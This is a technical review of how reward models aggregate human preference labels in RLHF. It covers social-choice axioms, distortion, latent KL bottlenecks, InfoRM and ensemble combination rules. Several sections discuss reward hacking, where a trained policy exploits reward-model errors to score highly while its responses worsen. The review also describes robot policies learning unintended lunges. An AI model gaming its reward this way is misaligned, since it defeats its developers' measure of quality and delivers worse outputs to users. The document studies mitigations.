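Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) take the first approach in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They assume that people's disagreements can be legitimate, so there is no single true ranking for a statistical method to recover, and they judge a method by whether it respects agreement where it exists. One axiom, Pareto optimality, requires the method to rank one option above another if everyone does. The other, pairwise majority consistency, requires it to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on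 every pair, if the reward model can represent such a ranking. They also assume that each option is a list of features and that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. They prove that, under these assumptions, the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of similar losses violate both axioms, even when every person supplies a complete ranking.

A numerical version of their construction shows how the Pareto failure happens. Options $a$, $b$ and $c$ have features $(2, 1)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, and their near-copies $a'$, $b'$ and $c'$ have features $(1.99, 1)$, $(0.99, 1)$ and $(-0.01, 0.005)$. Sixty per cent of people weight the features by $(1, 4)$ and 40% by $(-1, 0)$, so everyone values $c'$ at 0.01 more than $c$. The best fit gives a weight of about 0.27 to the first feature and almost none to the second, which places $c'$ slightly below $c$. The 60–40 splits between the three clusters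 drive the fit, and the first feature alone can reproduce them. Ignoring the unanimous preference for $c'$ barely raises the loss because the difference in value is so small.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this failure depends on the restricted reward function. If the model can give each option any reward, the Borda theorem applies, and an option that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda count. A large neural network is much closer to this case than a weighted sum of two fixed features is. In robotics, however, the restriction remains even with a flexible network, because a segment's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps. This sum weights the number of times the segment visits each state-action pair by that pair's reward, so the linear premise holds for segments even if the network can represent any per-step reward.

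The majority axiom fails without any such restriction, as the five-person case shows. But violating this axiom isn't always a mistake. In the example with 1 and 10 units, a rule that always follows the majority ranks $A$ first, even though $B$ has the higher average utility. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and do not claim to outperform existing methods.

Their alternative starts from the Copeland rule, which scores an option by how many others it beats by majority. Their version fills the ranking from the top, each time taking the highest-scoring option that some weighted sum of features can place there, and never ranks an option above one that everyone prefers to it. This satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear rewards that violated the two axioms less often than the linear Bradley–Terry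 model on both synthetic and real data. It leaves open how to extend this to non-linear reward models.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang judge a policy by the average utility it gives people. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people answer with Bradley–Terry errors at a given reliability $\beta$. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst possible population. At $\beta = 4.6$, someone chooses an option worth 0 over one worth 1 about 1% of the time. With one comparison per person and many options, no method can then guarantee a distortion below about 2.34. Borda count's guarantee is worse than this, but no worse than about 5.5.

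Some distortion is therefore unavoidable, whether or not the reward model is a Bradley–Terry fit. But a Bradley–Terry fit can lead to far more distortion than this minimum when developers limit how far the policy may move from a reference policy, usually the model before this training, as is normal for language models. Suppose 4% of people value $b$ at 1 and the other options at 0, while 96% value $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.22 and $b$ at 0. If nearly all comparisons involve $c$, the reward model ranks $a$ and $b$ by how often each beats $c$. At $\beta = 4.6$, $b$ beats $c$ 4.9% of the time and $a$ beats $c$ 4.6% of the time, so $b$ gets the higher reward. If the reference policy almost never produces $c$, the trained policy can't produce it often either, and it learns to produce $b$ rather than $a$. Yet $a$ is worth about five times as much as $b$ on average, and 70% of labels would favour $a$ in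 a direct comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and that it has no limit if the pairs can be compared with arbitrary frequencies.

These are worst cases, and the exponential one needs a large mismatch between the options people compare and the options the policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion is when the two match. A critic could also reject average utility as the goal, since it lets a few people with extreme preferences outweigh many others. Nash learning from human feedback, the method Gölz and colleagues find to be optimal, achieves a distortion of 2.34 under all these conditions. It trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any rival policy within the limit. It does not fit a single reward function, so it is an alternative to a shared reward rather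 than a way to repair one.

The objection about near-copies rests on weaker assumptions. Procaccia and colleagues assume that every annotator gives similar values to similar options. A near-copy then adds almost no information about what people want, so adding one should hardly change the rewards. They prove that the regularised Bradley–Terry fit fails this test. In the five-person case, suppose we add three near-copies of $A$, making six options, and people split evenly between $A$ and its copies. $A$ then has a Borda count of 54% and $B$ has 52%, so $A$ takes the lead. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that near-copies can also change the total probability the trained policy gives to $A$ and its copies.

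Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the problem with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art did after they added near-copies. They used one prompt and added the copies deliberately, and they draw no conclusion about how common the problem is. In the robot training loop, however, near-copies arise without anyone adding them. Once the robot has learned to lunge, the reward model gives more and more weight to comparisons with lunges.

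### What stabilisation can change

A stabilising technique could bring the learned rewards closer to the fit that would be best with unlimited labels, or it could change which fit is best. Only the second effect can change how the reward function resolves a lasting disagreement. Some techniques reduce random variation and leave the aggregation rule alone, as is usually expected, but others change the rule.

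An L2 penalty changes the sizes of the rewards but not their ranking, because the Borda theorem holds for any penalty strength. In the five-person case, with the loss summed over the three pairs and $\lambda = 0.5$, the fitted rewards become 0.16 for $A$, 0.33 for $B$ and −0.49 for $C$. The lead of $B$ over $A$ shrinks from 0.31 to 0.16. The penalty also fixes the zero point, which comparisons leave undetermined, by making the rewards sum to zero. The smaller gaps can affect a policy that has to balance reward against staying close to a reference policy, but they don't give the 60% any more influence.

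This result covers a penalty on the rewards themselves. Christiano and colleagues instead penalised the network's weights, which restricts the functions the network can easily represent. If the penalty per label stays fixed, this restriction could bias the fit even with unlimited labels. The example from Ge and colleagues shows that a restricted reward function can overturn a unanimous preference. A penalty that fades as labels accumulate avoids this bias, and a sufficiently flexible network then recovers the Borda ranking.

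With unlimited labels, averaging an ensemble of reward models still produces the Borda ranking. The loss has one best fit, apart from an added constant, so every member learns the same rewards. This is true even if each member is trained on a separate sample of labels, because the share of labels favoring each option in a pair is the same in every sample. But an ensemble can change the outcome if the system uses disagreement between members to choose queries, because this changes how often people compare each pair.

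Reweighting changes the target, and the effect depends on what receives the weight. Procaccia and colleagues weight each option by the fraction of the space of possible options that lies closest to it, so near-copies split a weight. They prove that this fit is robust to near-copies and that it ranks options by a weighted average of their shares. When they added the copies in the Paris test, the average rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same. Developers must choose a distance and the space of possible options, and different choices may produce different rankings.

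Weighting annotators changes the shares. In the five-person case, if a system rates the three people who favour $A$ as more reliable and gives each of them more than a third more weight than each of the other two, $A$ overtakes $B$. This is an improvement if the other two are careless, but if they simply want something else, the system has treated their preferences as noise and given them less weight.

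In the simulation by Xue and colleagues, where all annotators judge by the same true reward, the Borda ranking is close to the correct one, and a method that reaches it with fewer labels does what they need. When values conflict, the same method makes the model's answer more repeatable but not fairer. Developers can still use pooled labels to apply some other rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the pairwise shares are enough to compute the Copeland rule, which would choose $A$ in the five-person case. To find the option that most people rank first, developers would need more than one answer from each person.

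## Regularisation and temporal consistency in the reward model

Xue and colleagues change the usual training of a reward model mainly by adding one penalty to the loss. They describe the penalty as a way both to regularise the model and to make it consistent. "Consistent" has several meanings in this field, and the penalty concerns only one of them.

### Three meanings of consistency

A reward model is consistent over time if it keeps giving about the same reward to the same state and action as training goes on. A group of annotators is consistent if its members agree with one another. A ranking is consistent, or transitive, if it contains no cycles.

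Xue and colleagues aim for stability over time, which they call temporal consistency. If new labels contradict the old ones, the refitted model may give the same step a very different reward, and a policy that had begun to learn one behaviour has to start learning another. They report that this instability makes policies collapse.

Agreement between people is a property of the labels, so changing the reward model can't create it. A single reward function always ranks options transitively, even when the labels contain cycles, so no penalty is needed to enforce transitivity.

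A reward model can be stable over time and still be useless, for example if it gives every step a reward of zero. The model also has to change when new labels correct an error, such as the one behind the endless volleys in Pong. A good method would limit the effect of mistaken labels while still learning from correct ones, but a penalty on the model doesn't directly distinguish between them.

### The latent constraint

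An ordinary reward model maps a state and action directly to a number. Xue and colleagues split the model into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder consists of two small neural networks, which output the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution over a latent vector $z$ of $K$ numbers. The model draws $z$ from this distribution, and the decoder turns it into a reward. Xue and colleagues also considered correcting the rewards by adding or subtracting a value directly, but argue that choosing the corrections could be as hard as designing a reward function by hand.

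The penalty measures how far the encoder's Gaussian is from a fixed reference distribution $r(z)$, the standard normal, which has mean zero and variance one in every dimension:

$$L_c = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(z \mid s, a)\,\|\,r(z)\right)\right].$$

The full loss adds this to the cross-entropy loss on the labels, here called $L_s$:

$$L = L_s + \phi L_c.$$

The number $\phi$ sets the strength of the penalty. The regulariser and the consistency constraint are the same term. The loss does not compare the model's current predictions with its earlier ones. Xue and colleagues expect stability because the reference distribution stays the same throughout training.

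The KL divergence has a simple formula if the Gaussian's dimensions vary independently, with means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$. Premkumar and Lucioni (2026), in *The Diffusion Encoder*, give it as

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right).$$

Suppose $K = 2$ and the encoder gives one step means of 0.3 and −0.1 and standard deviations of 0.9 and 1. The first dimension contributes $\frac{1}{2}(0.09 + 0.81 + 0.211 - 1) = 0.055$ and the second contributes $\frac{1}{2}(0.01 + 1 - 0 - 1) = 0.005$, so the divergence is 0.060. If this were the average over all steps, the penalty would add 0.06 to the loss at $\phi = 1$ and 6.0 at $\phi = 100$. For comparison, the loss on the label in the first worked example was 0.37.

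The formula penalises the encoder for moving the mean away from zero and for being precise. A dimension with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a penalty of 1.81, because small values of $\sigma$ make $-\log \sigma^2$ large. The penalty is zero only if the dimension has mean zero and standard deviation one for every input, which makes it pure noise.

### How strong the penalty can be

Xue and colleagues use $\phi = 100$. They call it counterintuitive that such a large value helps, since researchers usually keep a penalty small so that it doesn't outweigh the labels.

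A strength of 100 is less extreme than it looks, because $L_c$ is an average over single steps, while $L_s$ is an average over comparisons, each involving two $H$-step segments. The strength is therefore equivalent to a weight of $100/(2H)$ on the total divergence in a comparison. For segments of 50 steps, that weight is 1.

There is also a limit above which the model learns nothing. If the encoder outputs the standard normal for every input, the penalty is zero. The best the decoder can then do is to give every step the same reward, so every predicted probability is one half and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. To get below this, the latent vectors have to carry some information about the segments, and they can't lower the preference loss by more than the amount of information they carry. That amount is at most $L_c$ per step on average, and so at most $2H L_c$ per comparison. It follows that

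$$L \geq \log 2 - 2H L_c + \phi L_c = \log 2 + (\phi - 2H) L_c.$$

If $\phi$ is larger than $2H$ (100 for 50-step segments), the right-hand side is lowest when $L_c$ is zero. The best solution is then a reward model that treats all inputs alike, which is called posterior collapse.

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, saw this happen in an image classifier with the same kind of penalty. They trained it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and varied the penalty's strength, $\beta$. The error rate rose sharply once $\beta$ passed about 0.01. At that point the latent vector carried less than $\log_2 10$, or 3.3, bits about the image, too little to distinguish ten digits. In a version with only two latent dimensions, the encodings of different digits spread out and overlapped as $\beta$ rose, until almost all the information about the digit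 was gone.

The agents trained by Xue and colleagues learned their tasks, so their reward models did not collapse. This may be because their segments were longer than 50 steps, their code scaled the penalty differently from the formula (for example by averaging over the latent dimensions), or training stopped short of the minimum. Anyone reusing the method should tune $\phi$ for their own segment length and implementation rather than copy the value of 100.

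### What the penalty minimises

Xue and colleagues state in a remark that minimising $L_c$ is equivalent to minimising the mutual information $I(X; Z)$ between the input $X$ and the latent vector $Z$. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and is zero when they are independent. If the remark were right, the penalty would only make the latent vector more concise.

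Their proof shows something weaker. It starts from the definition of $L_c$ and uses the fact that a KL divergence is never negative to conclude that

$$L_c \geq I(X; Z).$$

Alemi and colleagues had derived the same inequality in 2016. It makes the penalty an upper bound on the mutual information, and lowering an upper bound doesn't always lower the quantity below it. Premkumar and Lucioni give the exact relation:

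$$L_c = I(X; Z) + \mathrm{KL}\left(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\right).$$

Here $p(z)$ is the distribution of latent vectors across all inputs. The penalty therefore also pushes this distribution towards the standard normal, which is unrelated to how informative the latent vector is.

The penalty and the mutual information can move in opposite directions. For example, if a single latent dimension has variance one and the encoder gives every input a mean of 3, the penalty is $3^2/2 = 4.5$, but the mutual information is zero because the latent distribution is the same for every input. If training then moves half of the inputs to a mean of 1 and the other half to −1, the penalty falls to 0.5, while the mutual information rises to about 0.34 nats, or roughly half a bit.

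This doesn't undermine the method, because when the penalty is close to zero, the mutual information must be too. A strong penalty therefore does limit how much the latent vector can reveal. But the remark doesn't justify inferring the amount of information from the size of the penalty.

A larger problem is that a concise latent vector doesn't guarantee stable rewards. Xue and colleagues argue that the fixed reference guides the encoder in a fixed direction, however much the labels vary. But that direction is towards the same latent distribution for every input, which doesn't favour any ranking of behaviours. Reversing the sign of the decoder's output would change the sign of every reward and reverse the ranking, but leave $L_c$ unchanged. The penalty can therefore stabilise the rewards only by limiting how far labels of any kind can move them.

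### Results with simulated annotators

Xue and colleagues added their method to PEBBLE and tested it on six simulated tasks. Three of these, Walker-walk, Cheetah-run and Quadruped-walk, come from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl) and involve moving a simulated body. They measured the true total reward per episode for these tasks. The other three, Button Press, Hammer and Sweep Into, come from Meta-world, a collection of robot-arm tasks, and for these they measured how often the agent completed the task. The 100 scripted annotators described earlier provided the labels, and each result is an average over five runs.

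PEBBLE did much worse with these annotators than with a perfect teacher. Its score on Walker-walk roughly halved from about 1,000, and it never learned a workable policy on Quadruped-walk. The new method nearly matched the perfect-teacher result on Walker-walk and Cheetah-run, was near-optimal on Quadruped-walk, and approached the perfect-teacher result on Button Press and Hammer. On Sweep Into, it improved on PEBBLE but did not recover as fully.

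These gains are large and appear on quite different tasks, but the full method also has a new architecture and a new way of combining several reward models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The experiments that vary only $\phi$ are better evidence for that. On Cheetah-run, strengths of 1, 10 and 100 gave scores of about 200, 400 and nearly 600, and a stronger penalty also helped on the other five tasks. The Cheetah-run score was still rising at 100, so these values don't show at what strength the penalty would start to do harm.

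Xue and colleagues also varied the number of annotators on Cheetah-run. With a single imperfect annotator, both PEBBLE and their method did worse than PEBBLE with a perfect teacher. Their method clearly outperformed PEBBLE with ten annotators, and by a larger margin with 100. They conclude that the method suits diverse preferences.

The results may reflect the kind of error in the labels more than the number of people who gave them. Adding scripted annotators brings in no new opinions, since they all share one true reward, and it doesn't raise the expected error rate, because every annotator's parameters come from the same ranges. But a single annotator's errors depend on which parameters are drawn. That annotator may have $\beta = \infty$ and few flipped answers, which leaves little noise to remove, or a low $\gamma$, which produces the same short-sighted error repeatedly. A penalty can't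 correct an error that all the labels share. A group of 100 will almost certainly include careful, careless and short-sighted annotators, whose errors partly cancel. Comparing a single annotator with a group that has the same average error rate and short-sightedness could separate the two effects.

### Why a stronger penalty might help

Xue and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty works by narrowing the range of the rewards. They took 100,000 state-action pairs from different stages of training on Cheetah-run and predicted their rewards with models trained at different penalty strengths. The rewards lay between −0.6 and 0.15 at $\phi = 1$, and between −0.5 and 0 at $\phi = 100$. They argue that a model with a smaller range can be more accurate and stable because policies depend on relative rewards rather than absolute ones.

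The premise is correct but counts against the conclusion. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's total reward by that number, so the best policy remains the best. The range in this experiment shrank from 0.75 to 0.5. Multiplying the rewards of the $\phi = 1$ model by two thirds would narrow the range by the same amount, and it would be surprising if that tripled the agent's score.

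In practice, the scale of the rewards can affect how well an agent learns. Soft actor-critic, which trains PEBBLE's policy, adds a bonus for varied actions to the reward. If the bonus has a fixed weight, smaller rewards make it count for more and lead to more exploration. The scale also changes the size of the errors from which the agent's networks learn. These effects depend on the algorithm's settings and could help or hurt learning. A direct test would rescale the weakly penalised model's rewards to match the range of the strongly penalised model's, and vice versa, then train a policy on each. Xue and colleagues do not report such a test.

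A smaller range also makes fluctuations look smaller without making the ranking steadier. Suppose 60% of labels favour $A$ over $B$, but only 40% do after a batch of bad labels. Without a penalty, the fitted lead of $A$ goes from 0.41 to −0.41. With a penalty of $d^2/2$ on the difference $d$, it goes from 0.08 to −0.08. The swing is five times smaller, but the ranking still reverses, and an agent that maximises the reward still switches from $A$ to $B$.

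The penalty can make the ranking more stable only if it shrinks some differences more than others. It plausibly does, because encoding information in the latent vector reduces the total loss only if it lowers the preference loss by more than it raises the penalty. A feature of the robot's behaviour that correctly predicts 90% of labels can lower the average preference loss by 0.37 compared with guessing, while one that predicts 60% can lower it by only 0.02. Under a strong penalty, the model will tend to keep the first feature and drop the second. A pattern that fits only a few mistaken labels lowers the loss even less, so the model is unlikely to encode it, which leaves less for the next batch of labels to correct.

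Another of Xue and colleagues' observations fits this explanation better than it fits their own. With a larger $\phi$, the predicted rewards became more distinct, and only really good state-action pairs received high rewards. A plot of the latent vectors also showed a clearer, more compact pattern. The reward function had changed shape, which, unlike a change of scale, can alter which policy is best.

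Neither explanation has been tested against a direct measure of temporal consistency, though one would be easy to construct. One could save the reward model at regular intervals, rank a fixed set of states and actions with each saved copy, and compute how well consecutive rankings agree. A model couldn't do well on this measure just by making all its rewards smaller, because that wouldn't change their order. The analysis of reward ranges compares models trained at different penalty strengths and doesn't follow one model over time. The evidence that the penalty improves temporal consistency is therefore indirect, and comes mostly from the policies' higher scores.

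### L2 penalties and label smoothing

The latent constraint has older and simpler relatives. An L2 penalty can apply to the network's weights, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues, to the rewards, as in the Borda theorem, or to the latent vector. If the encoder's standard deviations are all fixed at one, the KL formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \mu_j^2,$$

which is an L2 penalty on the latent mean. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) points out this correspondence for encoders with a constant covariance, and adds that it breaks down when the encoder learns how much noise to use. Xue and colleagues let the encoder learn this. Their model can therefore keep one dimension precise and let another dissolve into noise, at a different level for each input. It would be useful to know how much this flexibility contributes, because an L2 penalty on the latent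 mean with fixed noise is easier to implement and tune.

An L2 penalty on the rewards leaves the Borda ranking unchanged when labels are unlimited, but the latent constraint may change it. Both $L_s$ and $L_c$ are averages, so collecting more labels doesn't reduce the penalty's relative weight. If a feature matters to people but predicts only a small majority of their labels, a strong enough penalty will remove it however many labels there are, and options that differ only in that feature will be tied.

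Label smoothing changes only the labels. Alemi and colleagues describe it as replacing the zeros in a label with a small positive number and rescaling so that the entries still sum to one. A label of $(1, 0)$ might become $(0.95, 0.05)$. The loss then rises once the model's prediction passes 95%, so the reward difference for a single comparison settles at no more than $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$.

This has the opposite effect on the fitted rewards from the assumption by Christiano and colleagues that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, although both build a 5% chance of error into training. Two cases show the difference. In the first, 90% of the labels for a pair favour $A$. In the second, the fitted reward for $A$ is already 8 higher than for $B$, and an annotator picks $B$ by mistake.

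| Training rule | Fitted lead of $A$ when it wins 90% of labels | Slope of the loss after the mistaken label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| Label smoothing (95% and 5%) | 1.82 | 0.95 |
| 10% of answers assumed random | 2.83 | 0.006 |

Smoothing shrinks the lead because it adds doubt to labels that already contain mistakes, whereas the random-answer assumption widens it by treating some of the labels for $B$ as errors. Smoothing also does little to protect a correct gap of 8 from a mistaken label. It helps earlier, by making the model less likely to learn such a wide gap.

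With unlimited labels and equally common pairs, smoothing doesn't change the ranking. If smoothing moves a fraction $s$ of each label's weight to the other option, an option that had a share $p$ of a pair's labels now has $(1 - 2s)p + s$. Every option's Borda count changes by the same formula, which preserves their order as long as $s$ is below one half. Smoothing also guarantees that a best fit exists, because no option can win 100% of its comparisons.

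Alemi and colleagues compared several regularisers on MNIST. Their classifier's error rate was 1.38% without regularisation, 1.40% with label smoothing and 1.13% with the latent penalty at $\beta = 0.001$. An earlier study had reached 1.23% with label smoothing and slightly different settings, so part of the gap between the two methods comes from tuning. The results are also weak evidence about reward models, because almost every MNIST image has a correct answer. The comparison therefore shows how well each method limits overfitting to good labels, but not how it copes with bad ones.

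### InfoRM and the bottleneck in language models

In language models, the closest counterpart to the latent constraint is InfoRM, a reward model that Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built for a different purpose. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model while its responses get worse. They attribute this to reward models that rely on features that happen to correlate with the labels, such as response length.

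They start from the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep what helps to predict the target and discard everything else about the input. The encoder is a language model with an extra output layer, which gives the mean and variance of a Gaussian for each response. The decoder is a small network that turns a sample from the Gaussian into a reward. For a preferred response $x^w$ and a rejected response $x^l$, with sampled latent vectors $z^w$ and $z^l$ and decoder $g$, training minimises

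$$-\log \sigma\left(g(z^w) - g(z^l)\right) + \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(z \mid x^w)\,\|\,r(z)\right) + \mathrm{KL}\left(p(z \mid x^l)\,\|\,r(z)\right)\right].$$

This is the same loss that Xue and colleagues use, except that it encodes whole responses instead of single steps. Miao and colleagues got their best results on prompts that test harmlessness with $\beta = 0.1$ and 128 latent dimensions. Here $\beta$ multiplies the total divergence in a comparison, so the model collapses at $\beta = 1$ by the argument above. For 50-step segments, $\beta = 0.1$ corresponds to $\phi = 10$, so the strengths used in the two projects are much closer than they appear from the values 0.1 and 100.

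In one experiment, Miao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human annotators to label pairs of responses, then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate annotators who often disagree. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to train a policy. With a standard reward model, the policy's score on the small model kept rising while its score on the large one fell, and the flipped labels made this much worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with or without flipped labels. This result, from a setting very different from robotics, supports the idea that a bottleneck filters out label noise. But random flips imitate careless annotators, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people want different things.

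With real human labels there was no true reward to measure against, so Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the trained policies' responses. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, to cancel out any bias towards the response shown first. On prompts that test helpfulness, the InfoRM policy won 54.5% of comparisons against a policy trained with a standard reward model and lost 12.0%. It still won 49.0% and lost 19.5% when the standard reward model was combined with a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference policy. This penalty is a common remedy for reward hacking and is separate from the KL penalty inside the reward model.

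A follow-up paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), repeated the comparison on four newer language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found more mixed results. InfoRM again beat the standard reward model by a wide margin on all four. However, on two of the models it lost both harmlessness tests to a standard reward model with a KL penalty on the policy. The following results are from one of those tests, Anthropic-Harmless.

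| Language model | InfoRM wins | InfoRM loses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9% | 28.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% | 37.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1% | 27.3% |

The losses suggest that a bottleneck in the reward model can't always replace a limit on the policy. Miao and colleagues therefore add such a limit. They noticed that responses which exploit the reward model lie far from ordinary ones in the latent space, so they subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with this distance. With this penalty, the Qwen2.5-7B policy won 33.9% of the same comparisons and lost 27.1%. The same research group produced both InfoRM papers and used GPT-4 as the judge in both, so the results are not independent.

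When people's tastes conflict, the bottleneck can remove features they care about, such as response length. Miao and colleagues found that policies trained with InfoRM gave much shorter responses than those trained with a standard reward model. They count this as a success because, they argue, people care about detail rather than length itself. But Zhang and colleagues found that verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement between annotators. The bottleneck's only information about what people care about is what helps predict the pooled labels. If half of the annotators prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, length doesn't help predict those labels, so the bottleneck removes it from the reward model even though every annotator has a preference about it.

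## Combining several reward models

Xue and colleagues train several reward models, each with its own latent constraint, and combine their outputs into one reward. They expect labels from many people to include outliers, so they use several models to reduce the influence of any single bad label. How well this works depends on how similar the models' errors are and on the rule for combining their outputs.

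### What averaging removes

Reward models trained on the same comparisons still differ, because each starts from random weights and is trained on the labels in a random order. Developers can increase the differences by giving each model its own sample of the labels, as Christiano and colleagues did. If they draw each sample with replacement and make it as large as the original set, each label has about a 37% chance of being left out of a given sample. A mistaken label therefore affects some models but not others. The models differ most on behaviour unlike anything in the labelled segments, where the labels hardly restrict the reward.

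Averaging reduces the errors that vary from member to member and leaves the errors that all members share. If each member's error on some input has variance $v$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average of $N$ members has variance

$$\rho v + \frac{(1 - \rho)\, v}{N}.$$

Averaging three reward models removes two thirds of the error variance if their errors are independent, but only 13% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, averaging a thousand models removes only 20%.

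Ensemble members can make the same errors because they learn from the same labels. If most annotators judge a clip by its ending, every member learns to overrate clips that end well. Language reward models may also share errors because they are fine-tuned from the same language model. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving trained ensembles of language reward models in 2022 and found that disagreement between members was only weakly related to their error. Choosing queries by this disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. They attributed the weak relation partly to fine-tuning every member from the same language model.

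### Cautious combinations

Even a small error in the average can matter, because the policy searches for the behaviour with the highest reward. Suppose the true reward for a steady walk is 0.5 higher than for a lunge. Two models estimate this difference correctly, but a third overrates the lunge by 3. The average then overrates the lunge by 1, which puts it 0.5 above the walk, so the policy learns to lunge.

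Two other rules guard against this by lowering the reward where members disagree. For members with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$, the mean, worst-case and uncertainty-penalised combinations are

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = \bar{R} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(R_i - \bar{R}\right)^2.$$

If three members assign rewards of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 to a step, the mean is 0.13 and the worst case is −0.1. The variance is 0.029, so the penalised reward is 0.10 at $\lambda = 1$. Developers have to tune $\lambda$ to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward quadruples the variance.

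*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) justifies the worst-case rule by explaining that the combined reward doesn't overestimate the true reward as long as at least one member doesn't. In the example above, the two accurate members would protect the policy from the third member's error. The rule fails when all members overrate the same behaviour. Otherwise it is pessimistic. If three members have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest of the three is on average 0.85 standard deviations too low.

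Both cautious rules also depend on each member's zero point, which comparisons don't determine. Adding 1 to every reward from the second member doesn't change any preference it predicts, but it raises the worst case in the example from −0.1 to 0.2. A plain average rises by the same amount for every response. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) addresses this in adapting the worst-case rule to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each trained policy implies a reward for every response. Before taking the minimum, the adapted method adjusts each member's implied rewards using data outside that member's subset, on the convention that the true rewards for a prompt average zero.

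The worst-case and penalised rules are closely related. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the single number with a probability distribution over rewards, from which one principle then gives the reward to optimise. One such principle is distributionally robust optimisation, which allows for the possibility that the distribution is wrong. When the cost of departing from the distribution is $\tau$ times the KL divergence, the standard solution is

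$$-\tau \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-R/\tau}\right].$$

For the rewards 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, this gives about 0.003 at $\tau = 0.1$. The result approaches the mean reward as $\tau$ grows and the minimum as $\tau$ shrinks. If the rewards are Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\tau)$, which is the uncertainty-penalised rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\tau)$.

Language-model researchers took up these rules in 2023. Miao and colleagues credit Coste's and Eisenstein's groups with showing that ensembles reduce reward hacking. But running several models with billions of parameters takes a lot of compute. WARM, by Ramé and colleagues (2024), instead averages the weights of several reward models to make one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single model.

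Later work is more cautious. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes that ensembles are more robust when their members were pretrained separately than when they differ only in fine-tuning. Even then, some failures occur in every member, so reward hacking persists. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also considers estimating uncertainty by prompting language models, which avoids training an ensemble but doesn't guarantee independent errors.

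### The confidence weights

Xue and colleagues use neither a plain average nor a cautious rule. They give more weight to members that they consider more confident about the input. For each state and action, they measure the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}_i$ between member $i$'s latent distribution and the fixed standard normal. The weights and the combined reward are

$$G_i(s, a) = \frac{e^{\mathrm{KL}_i(s,a)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{KL}_j(s,a)}}, \qquad \hat r(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i(s, a)\, \hat r_i(s, a).$$

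The system treats a large divergence from the standard normal as a sign of confidence, on the argument that an encoder with no information about an input will tend to output the standard normal, which incurs no penalty. It recomputes the weights for every step in a batch each time it updates the policy.

Suppose three members have divergences of 2, 5 and 3 and give rewards of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3.

| Member | Divergence | Exponential | Weight | Reward | Contribution |
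|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5 | 148.4 | 0.84 | −0.1 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The combined reward is about −0.04, compared with a plain mean of 0.13, because the second member outweighs the other two, which both give positive rewards. The weights grow exponentially with divergence, so a member whose divergence is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times as much weight.

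When divergences are small, the rule is almost the same as averaging. Divergences of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, for example, would give each member about a third of the weight. Divergences should normally be small at the penalty strength of 100 that Xue and colleagues use. A model that treats all inputs alike has a total loss of 0.69, so the minimum loss is at most 0.69. A model that reaches the minimum therefore has an average divergence per step of at most $0.69/100$, or about 0.007. If the code follows the published formula and training comes close to the minimum, the weights can differ noticeably only on rare steps or on behaviour unlike the labelled segments.

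Yet the weights made a visible difference when Xue and colleagues compared versions of their method on Walker-walk. Performance dropped clearly with a single reward model. Training fluctuated severely with plain averaging and was much more stable with the confidence weights. They show these results as learning curves for this one task, without final scores. The comparison with plain averaging suggests that the members' divergences differed by much more than 0.007 on at least some of the steps that mattered.

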